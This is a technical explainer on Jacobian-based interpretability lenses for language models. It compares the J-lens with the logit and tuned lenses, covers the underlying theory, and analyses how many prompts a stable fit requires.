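The slope of a function at a point is the change in its output per unit of change in its input, for very small changes. If f(x) = x², moving x from 3 to 3.001 moves the output from 9 to 9.006001, so the slope at 3 is about 6, and exactly 6 in the limit of ever smaller steps. At x = 1 the slope is 2; only a straight line has the same slope everywhere.

A function that turns one vector into another has many slopes, one for each pairing of an input coordinate with an output coordinate. The Jacobian is the table of all of them. Take a function with two inputs and two outputs, f(a, b) = (ab, a + b). At a = 2 and b = 3 its Jacobian is:

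| | Per unit of a | Per unit of b |
|---|---|---|
| First output, ab | 3 | 2 |
| Second output, a + b | 1 | 1 |

Raising a by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. Multiplying the table by any small change in the two inputs gives the change in the outputs, with an error that shrinks faster than the input change. At a = 0 and b = 3, the 2 in the table becomes 0, because b no longer affects the product. Transformers contain many such products. Attention, for example, multiplies the content of one position by a weight that depends on other positions, so the slopes differ from prompt to prompt.

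In a language model, the Jacobian measures how the final state at a position t′ changes with the hidden state h(ℓ,t) at layer ℓ and position t, while the layer's states at all other positions stay fixed. The entry in row i and column j is the rate of change of coordinate i of the final state with respect to coordinate j of the hidden state. If t′ comes before t, every entry is zero, since information moves only to later positions.

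### The J-lens, step by step

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to turn a hidden state into certain words with the particular use this prompt makes of that state. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the general tendency, so they averaged:

J(ℓ) = mean of ∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t) over prompts, source positions t and target positions t′ ≥ t

The fraction is the usual notation for a Jacobian. The reading then uses J(ℓ) in place of all the remaining layers:

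lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Unlike a translator, the J-lens has no offset b. Each row of W_U J(ℓ) corresponds to one vocabulary token and is called that token's J-lens vector. Up to the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and the token's J-lens vector.

Because the average includes later target positions, a reading can show words the model isn't about to output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers. It changed only in the last few layers to "edly", the fragment the model had to output next.

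The computation, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives as pseudocode, goes like this:

1. Run the model forward on a prompt and keep the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate i of the final state, add up its values over all positions, and run a backward pass from the total. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, returns the slope of this one number with respect to every earlier hidden state.
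3. At each layer, average the slopes over the source positions. This gives row i of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
4. Repeat for all d coordinates.
5. Repeat for every prompt, and average the matrices entry by entry.

A backward pass starts from a single number, so each output coordinate needs its own pass. For Gemma-3-4B, that means 2,560 passes per prompt, although software can run many of them together. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they used the penultimate layer's state as the target instead of the final layer's. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B.

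The second step sums over the target positions, whereas the formula averages over them. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses ready-made J-lenses to study AI agents, likewise describes the official code as summing over targets and averaging over sources. If the formula gives every pair of positions equal weight and all prompts have the same length, the readings are the same either way. With T tokens per prompt, the sum is (T + 1)/2 times the mean, or 64.5 times for 128 tokens, and the final normalisation cancels this constant factor. If the prompts vary in length, summing tends to give longer ones more weight. Averaging over each source's targets first, then over the sources, would also give a different matrix, with more weight on late source positions.

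### One matrix per relation

The idea of averaging a language model's Jacobians is older than the J-lens. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used it to read one type of fact at a time. One of their relations is "plays the instrument", which links Miles Davis to the trumpet. Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, and o the final state from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. Their approximation is

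o ≈ βWs + b

Here W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, averaged over only eight examples of the relation, and b is the average of o − Ws. The prompt for each example included the other seven as worked examples, so it was clear which relation was wanted.

The factor β corrects for slopes that came out too small. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it was 2.25. Hernandez and colleagues point to the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors, so a Jacobian can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. The J-lens doesn't need a β because it has no offset added to Jh, so a constant factor would cancel.

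They tested the method on 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first answer token as the model for most subjects. But for the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies generally did worst. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

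Ordinary linear regression from s to o did worse than W on the same eight examples. This is unsurprising because GPT-J has a width of 4,096, so eight pairs of states leave the response undetermined in over 4,000 directions. Each Jacobian contains the response to a small change in every direction, which is probably the main reason Jacobian methods work with so few prompts. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the J-lens beat both of the methods it was compared with using as few as ten. The eight-example comparison doesn't show how regression would do with thousands of examples.

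To find out whether the model depends on the directions in W, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map in reverse. GPT-J links Cat Stevens to the guitar. Let o′ be the final state it computes for him. The change to Miles Davis's hidden state that should turn the trumpet into a guitar is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where in practice they used an approximate inverse that leaves out W's weakest directions. They made this change and checked whether the model now put "guitar" first. On the relations they plotted layer by layer, this worked about as well as pasting in Cat Stevens's own hidden state, which is the most one could hope for. Relations whose maps matched the model more often were also easier to edit, with a correlation of 0.84. That figure comes from layers and ranks chosen to make the edits work, and the agreement was weaker when they chose the settings to match the model's predictions instead.

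The same maps can recover an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. The true answer was the model's top token on 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The map for the relevant relation, applied to the state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first on 54%. This shows that "London" is decodable from the state at "England". It is weaker evidence that the model was considering London in that prompt, because the researcher supplied the relation by choosing the map.

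*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) later tested W without the offset on GPT-J and Llama-7b. For morphology (relations between forms of a word), W alone did nearly as well as the full map. Hernandez and colleagues tested a broader set of relations and found that they needed both W and the offset. The J-lens drops the offset for every kind of content, so it probably loses some accuracy in reproducing the model's output.

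### When an average slope is also a regression slope

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that a J-lens equals the matrix of an unpenalised least-squares translator if the hidden states are normally distributed and the target is a smooth function of the hidden state.

The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let p(h) be a normal density with mean μ and variance σ². Its own slope has a convenient form:

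p′(h) = −p(h)(h − μ)/σ²

Integration by parts then moves the slope from f to p. As long as f doesn't grow too fast, nothing is left over at the ends:

mean of f′(h) = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh = ∫ f(h) p(h)(h − μ)/σ² dh = Cov(f(h), h)/σ²

The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line. For vectors, the same steps give

mean Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

which is the ridge formula with λ = 0 and unlimited data. Statisticians know this result as Stein's lemma.

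The function f(h) = h³ shows how much the normal distribution matters. Its slope at h is 3h², so for any input with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is 3. The regression slope is the mean of h⁴, which depends on the shape of the distribution:

| Input with mean 0 and variance 1 | Average slope | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from −1.73 to 1.73 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Normal | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace, with heavier tails than the normal | 3 | 6 |

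A regression slope is also an average of local slopes, but a weighted one. For a uniform input, the weights are largest in the middle and fall to zero at the ends, where h³ is steepest, so the regression slope is below the unweighted average. With heavy-tailed inputs it is above that average, because a few extreme points make the fitted line steeper.

Equal slopes don't make the line a good description of the curve. With the normal input, the best line still leaves 40% of the variance of h³ unexplained. With the uniform input, the regression line leaves 16% unexplained, and a line with the average slope of 3 leaves 53%. Yan and colleagues treat these as separate errors. One is the curvature that no line can follow. The other is the gap between the slopes, for which they derive an exact formula:

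regression matrix − mean Jacobian = mean of (f(h) − mean of f) r(h)ᵀ

Here r(h) measures how far the slope of the log-density at h differs from its value under a normal distribution. The gap is zero if the states are normally distributed, or if f is exactly linear, whatever the distribution.

In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. They use this to explain why J-lens readings from early layers are so noisy, but it is probably only part of the explanation. The post *R-lens* describes a variant that averages the same way but holds some quantities constant during the backward pass, such as the factors by which the model normalises its vectors. The variant gave clearer early readings on most of the models tested. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at the "Jordan" token at layer 4 instead of layer 20. Since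 this variant also uses one matrix per layer, the limits of linear maps can't account for all of the noise.

The identity also treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, when the final state depends on the states at other positions too. This omission may matter more than the shape of the distribution. The states at other positions come from the same text, so they correlate with the one we are reading. Suppose the final value is y = h + c, where h comes from our position and c from another, both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Changing h while c stays fixed changes y by the same amount, so the average slope is 1. Regressing y on h alone gives a slope of 1.5, because a high h usually comes with a high c. The two slopes differ even when all the variables are normal and the relationship is linear.

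Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both problems when they use Stein's lemma to motivate their template lens. This lens has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, including words that take several tokens, which the J-lens can show only as fragments ("black" for "blackmail", for example). For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead naturally up to it, and averaged the hidden states just before the word would appear. They then subtracted the average for the other words and multiplied by the inverse covariance of the states, much as in regression.

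If the identity were exact, the template lens should behave like the J-lens. On concepts that fit in one token, the two performed about equally well at reading and editing. But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer in early layers, a fault that Gurnee and colleagues also saw in the tuned lens. So the link to regression seems to explain why the readings often agree, without making the operators interchangeable.

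### Which directions survive the average

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the regression account because transformer hidden states are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few very large values. This is a good objection to explaining the J-lens by the Gaussian theorem, but it is less damaging to Yan and colleagues' paper as a whole, which includes a formula for the error and an attempt to measure it.

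Ostrow and colleagues also point out that an average of matrices need not resemble any of the individual matrices. They computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen3-14B, on texts ranging from Swahili Wikipedia articles to recipes. They then compared the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. The average matrix's singular values differed visibly from those of the individual matrices.

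Their own account asks what happens to a single direction v in the hidden state. A small push along v produces a response in the final state, and this response varies with the lag (the number of tokens between source and target) and with the context. They define three quantities:

- a(v), the magnitude, is the average size of the response over all lags and contexts.
- ρ_τ(v), the lag coherence, is the share of that size which remains after averaging the responses over lags within each context.
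- ρ_c(v), the context coherence, is the share of the remainder which survives averaging over contexts as well.

Multiplying them gives the size of the J-lens's response to v:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

A small example with two contexts and two lags shows how this works. For simplicity, all responses lie along one line, so each is a signed number.

| Direction | Context A | Context B | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | In the J-lens |
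|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Varies with lag | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Varies with context | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model responds equally strongly to all three directions, but the one whose effect reverses between contexts disappears completely from the J-lens. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which changes how the model has to process everything after it. So when a concept is missing from a J-lens reading, the model may still be using it in a way that depends on context.

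The product formula follows directly from the definitions, so it holds for any model. The theory's predictions about which content a J-lens will pick up need evidence. Ostrow and colleagues tested them on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around its own ring of states. They trained two-layer transformers with a width of 128 to predict the next token. They could raise a variable's magnitude by making it more persistent, or lower its lag coherence by making it rotate faster. When they varied persistence, the J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run. When they varied rotation, it did so in every run at the first layer they read and in all but one at the second. Their test of context coherence, in which an earlier token could flip a variable's meaning, also gave the predicted order but with more noise. The results are encouraging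 but come from toy models in which the researchers knew all the hidden variables in advance.

The theory offers a plausible explanation for the citrus example. A topic that the model must retain while copying a sentence should affect many later positions in much the same way, so it should have high lag coherence. The grammatical role of the current word changes from token to token and should mostly average out. Yan and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen3-8B, where a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The average may depend on far fewer pairs than the number of tokens suggests, and some variants of the fit reweight the pairs.

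The formula does not depend on how much the hidden states vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can dominate the J-lens while accounting for almost none of that variance. This fits with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a combination of a few J-lens vectors never captures more than 10% of the variance of Claude's hidden states. A ridge penalty, by contrast, shrinks low-variance directions the most, so a heavily penalised translator could lose some of the directions that matter most in a J-lens.

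A small share of the variance can have a large effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They took a vector for each concept, built from average hidden states, and split it into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the variance. They then used edits of equal size to swap the chosen item for another in either the J-lens part or the remainder. The new item appeared in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-lens part, compared with 5% for the remainder.

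### The J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens compared

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on prompts where the model should compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A typical prompt is a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, where the intermediate concept is Mars. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments before 58% depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% depth onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers.

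The lenses were then tested on how well they recovered concepts from six sets of prompts: multi-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, passages that suggest an unnamed concept, misspelled words, and rhyming couplets. A lens recovered a concept at k if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer. A single score combines the results for different values of k and equals 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first. Other tests measured the effect of editing the lenses' vectors and the lenses' agreement with the model's next token.

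| Test | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the intermediate concept | best on all six sets | second overall | worst overall |
| Change in output after removing the concept's vector, multi-step questions | about twice that of the others | about half the J-lens's | about half the J-lens's |
| Changing the answer by swapping two concepts | most often | less often | less often |
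| Matching the model's next-token distribution | worst through most of the model | usually second | best at every depth |

The J-lens outperformed the logit lens modestly on the multi-step questions and the unnamed concepts, and substantially on the other four sets. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing from the unnamed concepts and the couplets. In those two sets, the next token at the readout position was a full stop or a line break, and training a lens to predict that token does little to make it show anything else.

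The recovery test suits the J-lens's purpose of revealing unspoken steps, since Gurnee and colleagues chose prompts whose intermediate concept differs from the output. The same choice puts a lens trained on the output at a disadvantage. The score measures only how often a lens finds the right concept. It doesn't count the wrong concepts that appear alongside it, so we can't use it to judge how far to trust an unexpected word in a reading.

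In the editing tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed a concept by setting the hidden state's component along its lens vector to zero, then measured how far the output distribution moved. A large movement shows that the direction matters, but general damage could also cause it. The swap is a more specific test. It exchanges the sizes of the state's components along two concepts' vectors, leaves the rest of the state alone, and succeeds only if the model's top answer becomes the one that the new concept implies. The J-lens did best in models of three sizes. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of use as largely absent from the other two lenses. That seems too strong a claim about those lenses' directions, since removing them still had about half the effect.

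The J-lens does better on these tests and worse on the next-token test because these tests measure the effects of interventions, while the next-token test measures prediction. In the example with y = h + c, an operator with a slope of 1.5 would best predict y from h alone, but one with a slope of 1 would best predict the effect of changing h. Each slope is a correct estimate of its own quantity. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that in early layers the tuned lens predicts what kind of token the answer will be and then shows the most likely token of that kind, which would explain why it gives "red" so early. The J-lens leaves out such correlations. It also has no offset and mixes in effects on later tokens, both of which should make it worse at predicting the next one.

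The tuned lens is therefore the better choice for finding how early the model's eventual answer becomes predictable. For an intermediate step that the model never prints, the J-lens looks better, and the logit lens is a reasonable alternative. The choice matters less towards the end of the model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and logit lens rarely agreed on the top token between about 38% and 58% of the model's depth, although their vectors were becoming more similar. Their readings converged from about 62%, and all three lenses gave nearly the same result in the last few layers.

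In the first third of the model, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings, yet the tuned lens still predicted the next token better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that this advantage came from the offset b. The two lenses' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and removing b reduced the divergence between their predictions almost to zero, so the matrix A had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. This is slightly too strong, because a near-identity matrix still passes the hidden state through, but the improvement over the logit lens comes from applying the same correction to every prompt. The correction presumably shifts the predictions towards tokens that are common in all text, and it doesn't reflect anything the model has computed about the prompt.

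This may not hold for every model. Yom Din and colleagues' maps for GPT-2 have no offset and still beat the logit lens. That isn't decisive, since a matrix can imitate an offset if some coordinate of the hidden state is nearly constant. Hernandez and colleagues tried a map that only adds an offset to the hidden state, and it did worse than the full map on the relations they tested. Any tuned-lens study could easily add the same test by keeping A as the identity, fitting only b, and reporting how much of the improvement remains. Without this test, one model could appear to form its predictions earlier than another just because a constant correction helps it more.

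## How many prompts a fit needs

Gurnee and colleagues got useful readings from J-lenses fitted on as few as ten prompts, while Belrose and colleagues trained their translators on about 66 million tokens. Part of this gap is habit, but the two operators are also different kinds of statistical estimate. A J-lens is an average, which is usable after a few prompts and improves slowly as more are added. A translator or a probe is a regression on d coordinates, and without a regularization penalty it fails badly until the number of examples is well above d.

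### An average of Jacobians

Each prompt supplies a complete d × d Jacobian. Call it J + E, where J is the average over all text of the relevant kind and E is the part peculiar to that prompt. If the prompts are independent draws, the average over n of them misses J by a typical distance of

√(V/n)

where V is the mean squared size of E. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The width sets no minimum, because even one prompt gives a rough estimate of all d² entries.

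Ostrow and colleagues write the averaged Jacobian as a component that all contexts share plus an average of context-specific remainders. These remainders cancel little in a small sample, so a J-lens fitted on a handful of prompts probably carries some content specific to those prompts.

The square-root law also assumes that no single prompt dominates. Gurnee and colleagues report that individual Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed. If one prompt in a hundred has a Jacobian 100 times as large as the others, a ten-prompt fit will miss it about 90% of the time, but it will make up half of the average in a hundred-prompt fit that includes it. The lens would look settled until such a prompt was added, and then change. When Gurnee and colleagues used medians instead of means for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores stayed fairly consistent, so heavy tails don't seem to have done much harm in that case.

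### A regression on d coordinates

For ordinary least squares with normally distributed inputs, there is an exact formula for the excess error, which is the extra squared error on new inputs compared with the best possible linear map. The result is classical, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof:

excess error = σ² d / (n − d − 1)

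Here σ² is the variance of the part of the target that no linear map of the hidden state can predict. The formula applies to one output coordinate and requires n > d + 1. A regression probe has one output and a translator has d, but each output needs its own d coefficients, so the ratio is the same for both.

For a given set of inputs X, the errors in the d coefficients have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Averaged over samples, (XᵀX)⁻¹ equals Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. A new input also has covariance Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves the d × d identity matrix. Its diagonal sums to d, so the coefficient errors add σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the expected squared error of a prediction.

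The table gives the excess error as a multiple of σ² for two widths, that of Qwen2.5-0.5B (896) and that of a typical 8-billion-parameter model (4,096):

| Independent examples | d = 896 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.22 | 4.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With 10,000 examples, the narrow model's fit has 10% more squared error than the best linear map, and the wide model's fit has 69% more. The wide model's fit needs about 45,000 examples, or 11 per dimension, to get down to 10%.

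Error on the fitting data would make the wide model's fit look better than the narrow model's, even though it is worse on new data. The expected error on the fitting data is σ²(1 − d/n), which at 10,000 examples is 0.91σ² for the narrow model and 0.59σ² for the wide one. As *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) explains, the most common textbook analysis also measures error at the original inputs, which gives an excess of σ²d/n. For the wide model that excess is 0.41σ², compared with 0.69σ² on new inputs.

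Even the larger figure is probably too low for hidden states, which have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulations, the exact formula understated the error when inputs were heavy-tailed and samples were small. σ² also varies by layer. For a translator, it includes the effects of other positions and nonlinear steps on the final state, and more of these effects occur after an early layer than after a late one. The same number of examples should therefore give a worse fit at layer 5 than at layer 25, even though d is the same.

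One way to need fewer examples is to compress the hidden state to r coordinates before fitting. Sudjianto and Burakov show that if the compression loses signal with variance B, it still beats the full regression as long as

B < σ² (d − r) / (n − d − 1)

With 10,000 examples and r = 500, the limit is 0.61σ² at a width of 4,096 but only 0.04σ² at a width of 896. A compression that improves the wide model's reading could easily damage the narrow model's. (The result assumes that the researcher chose the compression before seeing the fitting data.)

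### What a ridge penalty changes

Ridge regression avoids the blow-up near n = d. Along a direction where the hidden states have variance s, the penalty λ multiplies the fitted coefficient by roughly ns/(ns + λ). The sum of these factors over all d directions is the effective number of coefficients the data must determine.

Suppose a model has width 4,096, and its states have variance 1 along 400 directions and 0.01 along the other 3,696. With 10,000 examples and λ = 1,000, the factor is 0.91 for the strong directions and 0.09 for the weak ones, so the effective number of coefficients is about 700 instead of 4,096. The error due to noise, measured at the original inputs, drops from 0.41σ² to about 0.04σ².

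But the ridge penalty also shrinks the weak directions' contribution to the answer to 9% of its true size. This bias is the same in every refit, so two ridge translators fitted on disjoint data can agree closely while both understate that contribution. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) analyses the error on new inputs for any λ, including ordinary least squares (λ = 0). Some of the directions that matter most in a J-lens are weak in this sense.

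Adding prompts with λ held fixed also weakens the penalty. In the example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples raises the factor for the weak directions from 0.09 to 0.5. A sweep over prompt counts therefore changes both the amount of data and the amount of shrinkage, and either could cause an improvement. Scaling λ in proportion to n keeps the shrinkage constant, so that the sweep measures only the effect of the data.

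### Positions are not independent examples

The n in these formulas counts independent examples. If a researcher takes 100 positions from each of 100 prompts, the regression has 10,000 rows but far fewer independent examples, the same problem as with Kaplan's 48 responses. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. With m positions from each of n prompts, and a correlation of ρ between positions in the same prompt,

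effective examples = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is only 0.05, the 10,000 rows carry about as much information as 1,700 independent examples. Taking more positions from the same 100 prompts could never raise this number above 2,000, whereas doubling the number of prompts would double it, so a token count can be misleading. The correction is exact for simple averages but only a guide for regression, and in practice nobody knows ρ in advance.

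The same reasoning applies to a J-lens, where the safest count is the number of prompts. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lenses for 24 training checkpoints of an open model. It averages over positions within each prompt and then over prompts, so every prompt has equal weight.

### The prompt-count sweeps

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the most direct evidence. Gurnee and colleagues fitted J-lenses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on between 1 and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and scored each lens on their concept-recovery and removal tests. With about 10 or more sequences, the J-lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and further data brought modest improvements. This is good evidence that the paper's main results don't depend on having exactly 1,000 prompts. However, it comes from a single model, and the scores average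 over many prompts, so individual readings from a lens fitted on ten sequences could still be noisy.

GPT-2-medium is an older model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. In fits on 128-token passages from Wikipedia, the error in its matrices themselves followed the square-root law. At any given prompt count, the error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20. Under a square-root law, reducing the error by a factor of four takes 16 times as many prompts, so if 50 are enough for layer 20, layer 4 needs about 800 for the same accuracy.

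More prompts can't remove every error in the early layers. They can bring the estimated matrix arbitrarily close to the true average Jacobian, but some error remains in the reading because no single matrix can capture the curvature. The GPT-2-medium measurements didn't include enough prompts to show how large this remaining error is.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) fitted lenses for the language layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. It compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when tokens with similar lens vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. A single prompt was enough to show the broad division between early and late layers, and the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000.

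It makes sense that a single prompt suffices, because the Jacobian from layer 10 is the Jacobian from layer 11 multiplied by the effect of one more layer, so neighbouring layers resemble each other even within one prompt. The sweep shows that the map of layers is stable, but it doesn't test whether a lens fitted on one prompt would show the right words.

The largest public fit is *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*. Inkling is an open model from Thinking Machines with about 950 billion parameters and a width of 6,144. The lens merges two halves fitted on disjoint sets of 125 Wikipedia passages each. The median same-layer CKA between the halves was 0.997 over 65 layers. This suggests that 125 prompts are enough to determine the overall geometry of a very large model's lens, at least in most layers. The median doesn't show how closely the halves agree in the worst layers, which are probably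 the early ones.

### What split-half agreement measures

An agreement score is easier to interpret when converted into an error. If the fits on two halves of the prompts have independent errors, each a fraction e of the size of the true matrix, the cosine similarity between them is about 1/(1 + e²). *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a similarity of 0.987 between fits on two disjoint sets of 25 documents, which implies an error of about 11% in each. By the square-root law, 1,000 documents would reduce this to about 2%. The 0.987 is also a baseline for comparing checkpoints. Fits on two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart near the end of training had a similarity of 0.9735, so the change was only slightly larger than the noise. The lens's creator advises against interpreting any smaller drift.

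High similarities arise partly because layers only add to the residual stream, so every Jacobian contains something close to an identity matrix, whatever the model has learned. A randomly initialised Olmo scored 0.509 against the fully trained one. After the identity was subtracted from both, the score fell to 0.008, as expected for two unrelated models. The same effect may also raise scores such as Inkling's 0.997.

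Fits to two halves of the data can also share an error, which comparing them won't reveal. While developing the Olmo code, its creator at one point recorded the state entering each layer instead of the state leaving it, which produced the neighbouring layer's matrix. That matrix had a similarity of 0.96 to a published lens, so the difference could be mistaken for sampling noise. A comparison with an independent fit of the same model revealed the error.

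For regressions, split-half agreement can instead be too pessimistic. Halving the data raises a J-lens's error by a factor of about 1.4, but halving 10,000 examples at a width of 4,096 raises the excess error of ordinary least squares from 0.69σ² to 4.54σ², because each half is close to the point where the fit breaks down. The halves could disagree wildly even though the full fit is usable. Comparing the full fit with one on, for example, 80% of the data is fairer, though the shared data will make the two agree somewhat too well.

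### Which result has settled

The number of prompts needed for a stable result depends on whether a study reports the matrix, the top-ranked tokens, the effect of an intervention, or a broader conclusion that combines many readings.

*JLD* (2026) shows that a method's measured performance can settle on fewer images than the fitted directions need. It applies a J-lens to an image encoder to measure how different two images look. The lens is a small set of directions in a 384-dimensional space, and an overlap of 1 means that two lenses span the same directions. A lens fitted on 10 images had an overlap of 0.877 with one fitted on 100, yet the correlations used to judge the method differed by less than 0.002. Lenses fitted on two disjoint halves of the 100 images overlapped the full lens by 0.935–0.963, and their correlations were within 0.0004 of the full lens's. Because each half is part of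 the full set, these overlaps somewhat overstate how stable the directions are.

The top-ranked token can be less stable than an overall score suggests, because a small change can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted pairs of J-lenses for Ministral-3-8B on disjoint sets of 100 texts in the same language, and read the same hidden states with both. The top token differed on 1–10% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer and language. Switching the fitting texts from English to Chinese changed it on 64–100% of prompts. At 100 texts, the kind of text therefore matters far more than adding a few more of the same kind.

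A disagreement rate of 10% matters little in an average over thousands of positions, but it weakens a claim about one word at one position. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a lens fitted on only 24 texts of up to 128 tokens for Qwen3-8B, far fewer than 1,000. But its result is a count of words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten tokens, averaged over whole responses, many facts and 13 layers, so much of the noise in individual rankings should average out. The study also uses the same lens for every fine-tuned version of the model, so sampling error in the fit can't by itself create a difference between two identical sets of hidden states. It could still make the lens more sensitive to a change in one version than in another. With so few texts, fitting a second lens on 24 others would be a worthwhile check.

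Yan and colleagues fit every variant of the J-lens they compare on Qwen3-8B to the same 200 examples, so no variant scores higher just because it was fitted on better texts. A different 200 examples could still change the ranking of two variants with close scores.

For causal effects, the main evidence is Gurnee and colleagues' removal test, in which the J-lens was ahead from about ten prompts. Geometry helps explain why so few were enough. If a concept lies along one direction and the lens's estimate of that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true one, projecting out the estimate still removes 81% of the concept. But it also shifts the hidden state perpendicular to the concept's direction by about 39% of the concept's original size, which can itself change the output. So the size of the change in output could look stable before the direction is accurate. A prompt-count sweep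 scored by the more specific swap test would be useful.

A J-lens therefore has no single adequate prompt count. Even if the overall scores plateau at 10 or 100 prompts, the top token at an early layer may still change as prompts are added. The sensible check is to recompute the study's reported result with more prompts, using several disjoint samples of each size, and see how much it changes.

### Pool size and training updates

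Training an operator by gradient descent on more prompts often means making more updates. For example, three passes over twice as much data takes twice as many updates. An improvement could therefore come from the variety of the examples or just from longer training. Kaplan's combined readout had more than twice the data of the prose readout and more than twice the updates.

*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) studies ELF, a diffusion language model that turns random noise into a sequence of vectors in many small steps and converts the vectors into tokens at the end. Du and Ma fitted an affine map from each vector to a token and measured how often it agreed with the model's own decoder. In their earlier runs, agreement rose from 79.6% with 768 training sequences to 97.6% with 12,288, but those runs didn't share a test set or a fixed training schedule.

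In the new experiment, every readout received 4,096 updates, each on 1,024 token positions drawn at random from its pool. That makes about 4.2 million exposures regardless of the pool's size. Three nested pools shared the same tests, one from existing data and one generated afresh:

| Training sequences | Approximate passes over the pool | Agreement, existing test | Agreement, fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
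| 1,024 | 4 | 96.43% | 96.32% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 97.10% | 96.98% |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 97.28% | 97.17% |

Making the pool 16 times as large added 0.85 percentage points, whereas the same increase added 18 points in the earlier runs. Du and Ma caution that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But the smallest new pool has only a third more sequences than the smallest old one and scores 17 points higher, so pool size can hardly explain most of the earlier rise. The amount of training and how it was done are more likely causes.

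A more varied pool helps a little when the training budget is fixed at this level. The fixed-exposure design doesn't show the best result each pool could reach. Every fit performed best on validation data at its final update, so longer training might have helped, and the largest pool had the most unused data.

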